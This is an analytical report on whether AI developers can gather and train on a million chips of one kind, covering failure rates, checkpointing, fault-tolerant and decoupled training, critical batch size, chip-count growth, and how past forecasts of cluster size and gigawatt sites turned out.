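An unknown site with a million chips of one kind is possible but unlikely. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and much of the rest is probably in smaller data centers, which are harder to find. A million Trainium2 chips need about 0.87 GW of IT power, and a million GB200s need about 2.1 GW. A site that large would be difficult to build without a visible substation, permits or local news coverage.

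Larger sites are under construction, but they may not hold a million chips either. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 4.1 million H100e for Meta's Louisiana site in early 2028. Epoch AI's projection for a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, implies almost nine H100e per Rubin chip. At that ratio, Hyperion would need about 470,000 chips if it used only Rubins, roughly the number of GB300s Colossus 2 already has.

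## Whether a million chips can work on one training run

No developer has reported a training run on a million chips. The largest job with a published chip count was a short test by Meta on about 98,000 Nvidia H100s. On a million chips something would break every few minutes, and restarting the whole job after each failure would leave almost no time for training. Newer methods keep most of the chips working through a failure, but researchers have tried them at this scale only in simulation.

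### How a run is divided

A language model is trained in steps on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each step, the chips process a batch of tokens and calculate how to change every parameter so that the model predicts the text a little better. The results are called gradients, and the step ends when the chips have applied them.

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers split both the model and the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, describes four ways of doing this, which Meta combined:

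- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among chips. The chips must exchange results within every layer of the model, so developers usually keep them inside one server.
- Context parallelism splits long texts among chips.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few layers. Each group passes its results to the next.
- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model on different data. The copies combine their gradients at the end of each step, so that all of them make the same change.

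Data parallelism tolerates slow connections best, so Meta used it for the longest distances. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, which held 128 copies of the model, each spread across 128 GPUs. The chips reached 43% of their peak arithmetic rate with 64 copies on half as many GPUs. The rate fell to 41% with 128 copies because Meta kept the batch the same size, so each copy had less to do.

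A million GPUs would hold about 7,800 copies of that size. Larger models need more GPUs per copy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes Meta's test on 98,000 H100s. The test ran 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters, each on 8,192 GPUs. The GPUs filled parts of four buildings. Messages between buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Meta's design keeps each copy inside one building. At 8,192 GPUs per copy, a million GPUs would hold 122 copies.

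### How often a million chips fail

In conventional training the copies wait for each other at every step, so one broken chip stops the entire job. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused roughly 78% of them. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, the rate for a million follows from two divisions:

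54 days × 16,384 chips ÷ 419 ≈ 2,110 days per chip

2,110 days ÷ 1,000,000 chips ≈ 3 minutes

Other failure rates give between half a minute and five minutes.

| Basis | Average time between failures, one chip | With a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s (2024) | 5.8 years | 3.0 minutes |
| Meta's recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs | 9.5 years | 5.0 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 years | 1.8 minutes |
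| Google DeepMind's assumption for simulations | 1 year | 0.5 minutes |

Meta's two later figures are hard to reconcile. The recurring job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but Meta's estimate is every 18 minutes. The figures may come from different clusters, perhaps an older and a newer one. Google DeepMind deliberately chose a harsh failure rate. All the measured rates are for Nvidia GPUs, and Trainium chips or TPUs may fail more or less often.

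Some faults make a chip calculate wrongly without stopping the job. Such errors caused 37 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and engineers traced them to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped to huge values. At the same rate, a million-GPU cluster would contain about 200 faulty servers.

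### Checkpoints and restarts

Developers protect a run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and of everything else needed to resume training. Saving often takes time away from training, while saving rarely means losing more work when a chip fails. A standard approximation gives the best interval:

interval ≈ √(2 × save time × time between failures)

If a million-chip cluster has a failure every three minutes and a save takes ten seconds, the interval between saves is about 60 seconds. Saving takes up a sixth of the time. Each failure destroys about 30 seconds of work on average, which is another sixth, so the cluster loses a third of its time. On Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs, the same ten-second save would be needed only every eight minutes, and the total loss would be about 4%. The approximation is rough for the million chips, because it assumes that failures are much rarer than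 one every three minutes. Saving in the background would reduce the loss.

Restarting takes longer than redoing the lost work. On about 100,000 GPUs, Meta needed up to ten minutes to replace the broken part, reconnect all the chips, load the checkpoint and complete the first training step. Reconnecting alone took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. If a failure happened every 18 minutes and each restart took ten, training would run for eight minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time.

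If failures on a million chips are random and come every three minutes on average, only about 4% of ten-minute restarts would finish before the next failure. A restart would probably also take longer than on 100,000 GPUs.

Full restarts work on smaller clusters. Meta spent more than 90% of elapsed time on useful training with Llama 3, and 95% to 97% in its 32,000-GPU job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

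### Training through failures

Meta's newer system restarts only the copy of the model that contains the broken chip. The other copies drop it from the exchange of gradients and continue training. The repaired copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one while the others train. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the combined gradient, and is then identical to the others.

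By Meta's calculation, each failure stops the whole job for only three minutes, and one of the 12 copies is missing for another seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80% effective training time

The three-minute figure appears to be partly a projection. In the test, the job stopped for about three minutes when a copy failed and for about 100 seconds more when the copy rejoined. Meta traced 90 seconds of this to a power-control feature and a software bug and found fixes for both, but had not yet repeated the test. With the stops Meta measured, effective training time would be about 72%.

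This system would not be enough for a million GPUs either. With a failure every three minutes and a three-minute stop after each one, there would be no time left for training. Repairs would matter less, because at ten minutes per repair, only about three of the 122 copies would be missing at any moment. The stop affects every copy, so it would have to become much shorter. Meta expects faster failure detection to help, since its system waits 60 seconds before it treats a GPU as broken.

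Google DeepMind has gone further and removed the need for copies of the model to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy. At every step, a learner sends one twenty-fourth of its parameters to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program combines the changes from whichever learners have reported and sends the result back, so a failure stops one learner at most.

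The team simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips. The table shows the share of the cluster's time that went to useful training. An "elastic" run drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest after a short pause.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronised job, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
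| One synchronised job, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

These results assume one failure per chip per year, which is harsh. At Llama 3's rate, a million chips would fail about as often as 170,000 chips do in the simulation, and even the elastic synchronised job would be more than 80% efficient. But the simulation also assumes that a job can reconfigure in tens of seconds, whereas Meta's stops lasted minutes. Recovery time matters at least as much as the failure rate in determining whether a million chips can train together.

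It also matters whether loosely connected learners produce an equally good model. In a test with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight learners with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training without failures. Sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight in tests on a smaller model. The experiments ran on thousands of real chips, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of Meta's.

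Another approach is to give the same data to several groups of chips, so that if one group fails, others can supply its share of the gradient. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for up to 600,000 GPUs and found that its version shortened training by 40% to 50% compared with plain duplication. It still requires two to three times as much computation as training without duplication, so a million chips would do the useful work of perhaps 330,000 to 500,000.

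### Why larger batches stop helping

Adding copies of the model normally makes the batch larger. Llama 3's batch was 16 million tokens for most of the run, or about 1,000 tokens per GPU. A million GPUs at that ratio would need a batch of about a billion tokens.

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the model needs fewer steps. Beyond a certain size, though, the additional tokens mostly repeat information that the rest of the batch already contains. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with this formula:

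tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, the model needs twice the minimum amount of data to reach a given quality. Larger batches need still more data and save few additional steps.

Bergsma and colleagues also quote an earlier fit, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a training set of D tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, that is 87 million. This fit uses a stricter definition of critical batch size, the size at which training needs 20% more data than the minimum. By the formula above, the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum data is five times larger, about 435 million tokens.

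These numbers allow a rough comparison between two clusters that both give each GPU 1,000 tokens per step:

| GPUs | Batch | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 million tokens | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion tokens | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Ten times as many chips would finish the job only 3.7 times faster. The fit comes from a model with 302 million parameters, so the exact figures could be far off for a frontier model.

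Developers can avoid much of this loss by training a larger model. A model that uses ten times as many parameters per token needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token, so the same batch keeps ten times as many chips busy. If a model used about 4 trillion parameters per token, roughly ten times Llama 3's 405 billion, and each step took as long as Llama 3's, a million GPUs would need a batch of only about 100 million tokens.

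More training data also helps. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data and does not depend on model size, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result. The critical batch size also rises during a run, according to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), so a developer could start with fewer chips and add more later. Meta increased Llama 3's batch size during training from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million.

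### The cost of exchanging gradients

Within a site, exchanging gradients between copies takes little time. A model with 2 trillion parameters has 4 terabytes of gradients at two bytes each. Spread over the 8,192 GPUs of one copy, that is about 490 megabytes per GPU. Meta passes the gradients around a ring that includes one GPU from each copy, and each GPU sends almost twice its own share:

2 × (12 − 1) ÷ 12 × 490 MB ≈ 0.9 GB

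In Meta's measurements, a GPU exchanged gradients at 40 to 45 gigabytes per second, so this exchange takes about 0.02 seconds. Heavy traffic on the links between buildings, which have less capacity than those inside, could triple that time. A training step took about 20 seconds, so the exchange would still take well under 1% of the step. GPUs within a copy of the model exchange far more data, so each copy has to stay on fast local connections.

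Between distant sites, the total volume of data matters more. Each copy sends 8,192 × 0.9 GB, or about 7.3 terabytes, per step. If the copies were at different sites, each would need a connection of about 3 terabits per second to send this within 20 seconds. Google DeepMind's method sends one twenty-fourth of the parameters at each step, which reduces the required speed to roughly 120 gigabits per second. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce it to about 30 gigabits per second. In a test on a small model, using 4 bits increased the prediction error by 0.09%, while using 2 bits increased it by 32%.

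Google DeepMind has also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained the 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The speed comparison is weak evidence because the team had not reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, as a developer would for a real one. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" in its technical paper. But the experiment showed that the method can work over ordinary connections between data centers.

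*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that, with H100-era technology, moving data starts to lower efficiency in runs above 10^28 operations. A million H100s running for 90 days at the speed of Meta's test would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations. By that estimate, data movement alone would not prevent a million-GPU run, but the estimate is of little use for judging runs split across sites with slow connections between them.

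### Networks advertised for a million chips

Google advertises a network for more than a million of its newest training chips, the TPU 8t. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a pod connects 9,600 chips directly, and a network called Virgo links up to 134,000 chips in one data center. Google's software can extend training to "more than 1 million TPU chips in a single training cluster". Google Cloud says such a cluster spans several data center sites. At 134,000 chips per data center, a million chips would need at least eight data centers.

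Google's Virgo network has a capacity of 47 petabits per second, or about 350 gigabits per second for each chip, according to Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*. Very large runs reach other sites through a different network, Jupiter, which is Google's general data center network. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google promises "near-linear scaling" for up to a million chips, meaning that doubling the chips would almost double the speed. These announcements describe what the system can support, not a cluster in operation. It is also doubtful that Google will receive a million TPU 8t chips in 2026.

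Google offers a similar system, A5X, with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. *NVIDIA’s Rubin Lands Inside Google’s Virtual Machine* (Zafar) gives its limits as 80,000 GPUs in one data center and 960,000 across several sites. Even if Google counts each package as two GPUs because it contains two dies, a full-size A5X cluster would need 480,000 packages, which is probably more Rubin packages than Nvidia had sold to all customers by late October 2026.

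Microsoft's claims for training are more modest. It built the first large cluster of GB300 systems for OpenAI, on a network that it designed to train models efficiently on "tens of thousands of GPUs". It also plans to install a total of hundreds of thousands of these chips across its data centers worldwide.

### The largest known runs

Meta has published more about the size of its training jobs than the other frontier labs, so most of the known figures are Meta's.

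| Job | Chips | Date | Share of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs | Reported in September 2025 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3, largest model | 16,384 H100s | 2024 | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 GPUs | Disclosed in 2025 | 3.2% |
| Meta's fault-tolerance test | About 98,000 H100s | Reported in early 2026 | 9.8% |

Only the first three were sustained training jobs. Meta ran the 98,000-GPU test once, briefly, and then had to wait until that many GPUs were available again. A million chips is therefore about 30 times the number used in the largest sustained run with a known chip count.

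Other labs may have trained on more chips without publishing the number. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Colossus 2 to be training large models early in 2026, but knowing the size of a cluster isn't enough to tell how many chips each job uses. The size of Google's largest runs is especially hard to estimate from outside because Google trains across several data centers.

But a million-chip training run in 2026 is very unlikely. Anthropic also has to serve customers with its million Trainium2 chips, and any lab needs a large part of its capacity for experiments and smaller training jobs. Labs with Nvidia's newer GPUs can match a million H100s with fewer than 500,000 chips, and would probably have fewer chip failures in total.

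### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could use a million chips sooner than ordinary training on text. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Some chips generate the attempts, called samples or rollouts, while others calculate gradients and update the parameters.

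The chips that generate samples can work in many small groups, each with its own copy of the model. The groups don't exchange gradients. They occasionally receive new parameters and send back text with some numerical data, which is much smaller than the gradients of a large model. Sending an update of 2 trillion one-byte parameters takes less than three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, and a site can continue with slightly older parameters while it waits. Sample generation is therefore easier to spread over distant sites than gradient calculations.

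Failures are also easier to contain. If a group of generating chips breaks down, the run loses some samples or receives them late, but the other groups can continue. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) presents RobustRL, a system that identifies whether a broken machine was generating samples or training the model, restarts only the affected part, and keeps the samples already in progress.

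Such a run might still not use a million chips of one kind. Google designed the TPU 8t mainly for large-scale training on text and the TPU 8i for generating samples and serving users. A lab that used both would split the total between two kinds of chip. Counting these runs also requires a broader definition of a training run, because most of the chips would produce training data rather than adjust the parameters.

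## How fast chip counts grow, and how earlier forecasts fared

The computing capacity of the world's AI chips more than tripled in the year to September 2025, while the number of chips only doubled. The rest of the growth came from better chips. Most forecasts of large clusters are about capacity, so even an accurate one can be a poor guide to the number of chips.

### Two sources of growth

Total capacity is the number of chips times their average performance, so the growth rates multiply:

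growth in capacity = growth in number of chips × growth in performance per chip

Epoch AI estimates that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every six to eight months. It fitted this trend to the capacity sold each quarter, but if sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock grows equally fast.

Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, with the lower Trainium2 count it adopted later, gives the split for one year. Vendors had sold about 9.0 million chips by the end of September 2024, with a capacity of 4.9 million H100e. A year later the totals were 18.5 million chips and 15.9 million H100e. The average chip therefore improved from 0.54 to 0.86 H100e:

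3.3 ≈ 2.05 (number of chips) × 1.6 (performance per chip)

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. Performance per chip also grew 1.6-fold a year, so the machines' total performance grew 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the same 1.6-fold rate for the performance of individual chips since 2015.

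New sales followed a different pattern from the total stock. Vendors sold about 2.2 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.5 million a year later, an increase of 11%, while the capacity they sold rose 2.8-fold. The 11% is uncertain because the table includes a speculative estimate of 250,000 older Amazon chips per quarter in 2024 and none in 2025. Without them, the increase is about 25%.

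The computing capacity Nvidia sold grew first through more chips, then mainly through more powerful ones. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, the number of chips it sold rose 2.7-fold, while the average chip became slightly weaker because many of the additional ones were H20s for China. In the following year, Nvidia sold 3% fewer chips, but with 2.9 times the capacity, as buyers moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Unit sales fell because the US restricted exports of the H20. Excluding the H20, they rose 28%.

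| What grew | Period | Capacity | Number of chips | Performance per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | September 2024 to September 2025 | 3.3× | 2.05× | 1.6× |
| World quarterly sales | Third quarter, 2024 to 2025 | 2.8× | 1.1× | 2.5× |
| Nvidia's quarterly sales | Third quarter, 2023 to 2024 | 2.4× | 2.7× | 0.9× |
| Nvidia's quarterly sales | Third quarter, 2024 to 2025 | 2.9× | 0.97× | 2.9× |
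| Google's TPU deliveries | Third quarter, 2024 to 2025 | 4.4× | 1.4× | 3.1× |
| OpenAI's fleet | During 2025 | 4.5× | About 2.8× | About 1.6× |
| Leading supercomputers | Per year, 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.6× |

Unit sales grew quickly again in 2026. Nvidia sold about 3.8 million Blackwells in the eight months to mid-2026, or 1.4 million a quarter, up from 890,000 in the third quarter of 2025. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose 65% in one quarter of 2026, and their capacity doubled.

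But capacity growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. The 3.3-fold rate includes that surge, so 2.5-fold is the better starting point for a forecast made in 2026.

### OpenAI's growth in 2025

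Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in a year, from about 385,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI has not published its chip counts, so these figures are approximate.

The estimates of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 were 1.07 million GPUs, based on capacity, and 1.14 million, based on power. A year earlier nearly all its chips were probably Hoppers. If all of them were, the same two methods give about 385,000 and 410,000:

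1.07 million ÷ 385,000 ≈ 2.8

1.14 million ÷ 410,000 ≈ 2.8

OpenAI probably also had some A100s, which have about a third of an H100's capacity. If an A100 needs about 1,000 W, around 360,000 Hoppers and 80,000 A100s would match both the 0.6 GW that OpenAI disclosed for 2024 and Epoch AI's capacity estimate. If OpenAI kept those A100s, its chip count grew about 2.6-fold in 2025.

OpenAI's electrical power rose 3.2-fold in the same year, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, so capacity per watt improved about 1.4-fold. This matches Epoch AI's estimate that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, but it is not independent evidence for that estimate, because Epoch AI used chip specifications to convert OpenAI's power into capacity.

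### Growth of the largest site

The record capacity of a single data center has also grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. This rate is less certain than the one for world sales because it comes from only ten record-setting steps. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, 90% of the simulated rates were between 2.3 and 5.1. Epoch AI also reports that record IT power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

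The number of chips at the largest site did not follow a steady trend. The table lists the sites that have held the record for capacity. It omits Meta's Prometheus because Epoch AI has since cut its estimate of that site's capacity. The chip counts for New Carlisle and Fairwater are each site's capacity in H100e divided by the H100e of one chip.

| Record from | Site | Capacity (H100e) | Chip model | Approximate number of chips |
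|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | H100 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | H100 and H200 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Trainium2 | 457,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | B200 | 146,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Trainium2 | 718,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Trainium2 | 1.05 million |
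| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.11 million | GB200 and GB300 | 440,000 |

Fairwater Atlanta took the record from New Carlisle in October 2025 with more capacity but only about a third as many chips. Extrapolating chip counts from one record holder to the next would therefore have given different forecasts depending on the month.

Comparing sites that use Nvidia chips gives a more regular result. Between Colossus 1 in September 2024 and Colossus 2 in mid-2026, capacity grew 3.7-fold a year, the number of chips 2.2-fold and performance per chip 1.7-fold.

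In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected about 2 million H100e at Google's Goodnight site in October 2027 and 3.5 million at a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a month later. Colossus 2 has expanded since that forecast.

### Why new chips delay a million of one kind

When a better chip arrives, buyers switch to it, and the count for the new kind starts from zero. Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s peaked at about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 127,000 a year later. Google's deliveries of the TPU v5e fell from 416,000 in early 2024 to 96,000 a year later, and then stopped. A lab therefore has only about two years to collect a million of one kind.

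Newer chips are also more powerful, so a lab needs fewer of them for the same work. A lab that wants another 2.5 million H100e can buy 2.5 million H100s or about a million Blackwells. If a Rubin is worth almost nine H100e, as Epoch AI's projection for Cedar Rapids implies, fewer than 300,000 Rubins would be enough.

Power has a similar effect at a single site, because newer chips each draw more. One gigawatt of IT power can run about 690,000 H100s but only 480,000 GB200s.

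Estimates of OpenAI's fleet suggest that the change of chip generation delayed its reaching a million of one kind by about a year. If OpenAI had bought only Hoppers in 2025 and its computing capacity had grown just as fast, it would have passed a million Hoppers in about August 2025. If its power had grown just as fast, which is more realistic because Hoppers use more electricity for the same work, it would have passed a million in about October. Instead, it ended the year with around 640,000 Hoppers and 430,000 Blackwells, and probably reached a million Blackwells only in the autumn of 2026 or later.

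A lab can still reach a million of one kind more easily with each generation if total sales grow fast enough. OpenAI had roughly 15% of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold. With the same share of Blackwells, it would have a million once Nvidia had sold about 6.7 million. Nvidia had sold around 6.3 million by mid-2026.

Trainium2 avoided much of this delay. Each chip has only two-thirds of an H100's capacity, so Anthropic needed many of them, and Amazon kept installing the same model for more than a year.

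A lab can keep a million older chips running long after it stops buying them, though they make up a shrinking share of its capacity. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that older Nvidia generations usually fall below half of total capacity about four years after their introduction.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the best-known forecasts of cluster size. *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, projects the size of the largest training clusters from the growth of training compute, about 3.2-fold a year. It forecasts that the largest cluster in about 2026 will have about 1 million H100 equivalents, cost tens of billions of dollars and use about 1 GW of power.

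Colossus 2 matches all three numbers in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that it had 1.11 million H100e, 946 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. Aschenbrenner did not specify whether he meant IT power or total facility power. Colossus 2 needs about 1.1 to 1.3 GW with cooling and other overhead, so the forecast holds either way.

Two errors in the power forecast partly cancelled out. Aschenbrenner assumed 1,000 W per H100 equivalent (H100e) in every row of his table. An actual H100 needs about 1,450 W of IT power, so his figure of 100 MW for a 2024 cluster was too low. By 2026, more efficient chips had reduced the requirement to about 850 W per H100e at Colossus 2, which is less than he assumed.

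The forecast is less accurate if "training cluster" means chips that train one model together, because Colossus 2 has several users and no developer has reported a training run of that size.

Nor did the forecast imply a million chips. Colossus 2 had about 440,000 GPUs when it passed a million H100e.

His next row, for 2028, has 10 million H100 equivalents and 10 GW, which looks too high for a single site. The largest planned data center that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 GW of IT power when it is complete in 2028. A 10 GW cluster would have to combine several sites.

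### Pilz and colleagues on the number of chips

Pilz and colleagues forecast chip numbers directly. They extended the trends of the leading AI supercomputers, starting from Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025. They define a supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus, which is close to this report's definition of a site.

The paper measures performance in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic, but this makes little difference once both are converted to H100 equivalents. Its power figures are most fairly compared with IT power, because the 300 MW it gives for Colossus 1 works out to 1,500 W per chip, about the same as Epoch AI's IT power for an H100.

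| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2, mid-2026 | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 1.5 |
| H100 equivalents | 500,000 | 1.11 million | 2.2 |
| Power | 600 MW | 946 MW | 1.6 |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | About $24 billion | 1.7 |

The $24 billion is estimated from Epoch AI's capital cost figure of $35.8 billion, which includes buildings and cooling. Epoch AI calculates that about $30 billion of every $44 billion in capital cost typically goes to computing hardware.

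The result also depends on the exact date. If part of Colossus 2's last phase started after June, New Carlisle was still the largest site in June, with 690,000 H100e, and the capacity forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.4.

Rounding may explain part of the gap. Growth of 1.6-fold a year from March 2025 gives about 360,000 chips by June 2026, rather than 300,000. If performance per chip grew at the same rate, the total would be about 650,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had 22% more chips than this projection, and each chip was 40% more powerful than projected. Most of the remaining error therefore came from performance per chip, which jumped 2.5-fold when Blackwell replaced Hopper instead of rising smoothly.

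The trend itself also understated how fast the performance of company-owned machines was growing. Pilz and colleagues included government supercomputers, such as Summit and Frontier in the United States, which led the field until 2023. They noted that the performance of industry machines had grown faster, 2.7-fold a year, and that using this rate would raise the forecast.

In Pilz and colleagues' table, the leading supercomputer has 800,000 chips in June 2028, 1.3 million in June 2029 and 2 million in June 2030, so it would pass a million around the end of 2028. If New Carlisle has as many Trainium2 chips as Epoch AI estimates, it reached a million in March 2026, more than two years earlier. Pilz and colleagues based their trend mostly on Nvidia GPUs, so extrapolating it could not predict a site full of weaker chips.

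The forecast may prove too early for Nvidia sites. If the largest one grew 1.6-fold a year from 440,000 chips, it would pass a million in spring 2028. But Meta's Hyperion would need only about 470,000 Rubins to reach its projected 4.1 million H100 equivalents that year.

Their forecast of world production is harder to judge. They expected factories to produce 7.4 million to 144 million chips in 2030. Vendors had already sold about 9.5 million in the year to September 2025, more than the low end. But the low end started from shipments of Nvidia's H100 alone, while the 9.5 million includes many weaker chips, such as the TPU v6e and the H20.

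### Epoch AI's dates for the first gigawatt sites

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI named five data centers that would "likely cross the 1 GW mark of total facility power" in 2026, and gave a month for each. Its current rankings use IT power instead, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with the forecast.

The table multiplies IT power by 1.2 for Amazon's site and by 1.2 to 1.4 for three others. For Abilene, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building.

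| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate of IT power | Facility power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW in March 2026 | 1.09 GW | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW in June 2026 | 1.1–1.3 GW | About four months late |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026, "borderline" | 636 MW in June 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW | Probably not reached |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW on 30 November 2026 | 0.8–0.95 GW | At least six months late |
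| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW in November 2026 | 1.18 GW | About four months late |

Epoch AI was right that several sites would pass 1 GW in 2026, but every date it gave was too early. Construction at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene continued roughly as planned but took longer. Prometheus was also late, and even the November figure assumes that its gas power plants were running by then.

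Microsoft's Fayetteville site, in Georgia, seems to be the one Epoch AI now lists as Fairwater Atlanta. The forecast for it was probably wrong about size rather than timing, because all four buildings had opened by June and the site's estimated power was still below 1 GW. IT power estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, though, so the site may have reached 1 GW.

Some lateness was to be expected because Epoch AI's analysis of how long gigawatt sites take to build dates each milestone to the earliest point at which Epoch AI expects a site to have reached the threshold. These dates are useful as lower limits, but a central estimate should be a few months later.

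Judging the forecast by IT power would be a mistake and would make it look much less accurate. New Carlisle didn't pass 1 GW of IT power until around October 2026, so the January forecast would be off by nine months instead of two, and Abilene would not have passed 1 GW.

The same announcement included a forecast for Microsoft's other Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. Epoch AI expected the first phase in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. The first building opened around mid-April, about a month late, and Epoch AI now projects completion in the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months later than it had forecast. This suggests that small early delays can grow considerably over a large project.

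### The 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2

Epoch AI also predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with "a compute capacity of 1.4 million H100e", but did not say in which month it would reach that capacity. In August the site had 1.11 million, 21% below the forecast. The latest power estimate implies nearly 1.5 million by about December, so the site probably reached the forecast by the end of the year.

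Both figures are in H100e, so the units match, but SpaceX's own chip counts support only the first 1.11 million.

*Our gigafactory of compute*, a page from SpaceX's AI company xAI, mentions "a roadmap to 1M GPUs" for Colossus but gives no date or chip model, so the claim can't be graded. If the roadmap covers both Memphis sites, they were still short of the target at the end of 2026, with about 800,000 GPUs between them. The page's existing count is also unclear, since it gives 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another.

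Companies' targets for 2025 fared better. Sam Altman's prediction of a million GPUs for OpenAI was about right if all kinds are counted, and Anthropic reached Amazon's target of a million Trainium2 chips at most four months late.

### How large the errors were

The three sources of error can be compared by how far each would put a forecast wrong.

- **Delay.** If record capacity doubles every seven months, a site that opens four months late has about two-thirds of the capacity the trend predicts for that day. The forecast is then too high by a factor of 1.5.
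- **Units.** Reading H100e as chips overstates the number of Blackwells by a factor of 2.5, and the number of Rubins by almost nine. Confusing IT power with facility power causes an error of 1.2 to 1.4.
- **Trend.** Assuming growth of 3.3-fold a year when the true rate is 2.5 makes a forecast 1.3 times too high after one year and 1.7 times after two.

World capacity illustrates the last error. It was about 12.2 million H100e in mid-2025, so 3.3-fold growth would have brought it to 40 million by mid-2026. The actual total was roughly 32 million.

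The choice of unit matters most when forecasting the number of chips at the end of 2026, because confusing units causes just as large an error in a forecast for next month as in one for years ahead, while an error in the trend grows with each additional year.
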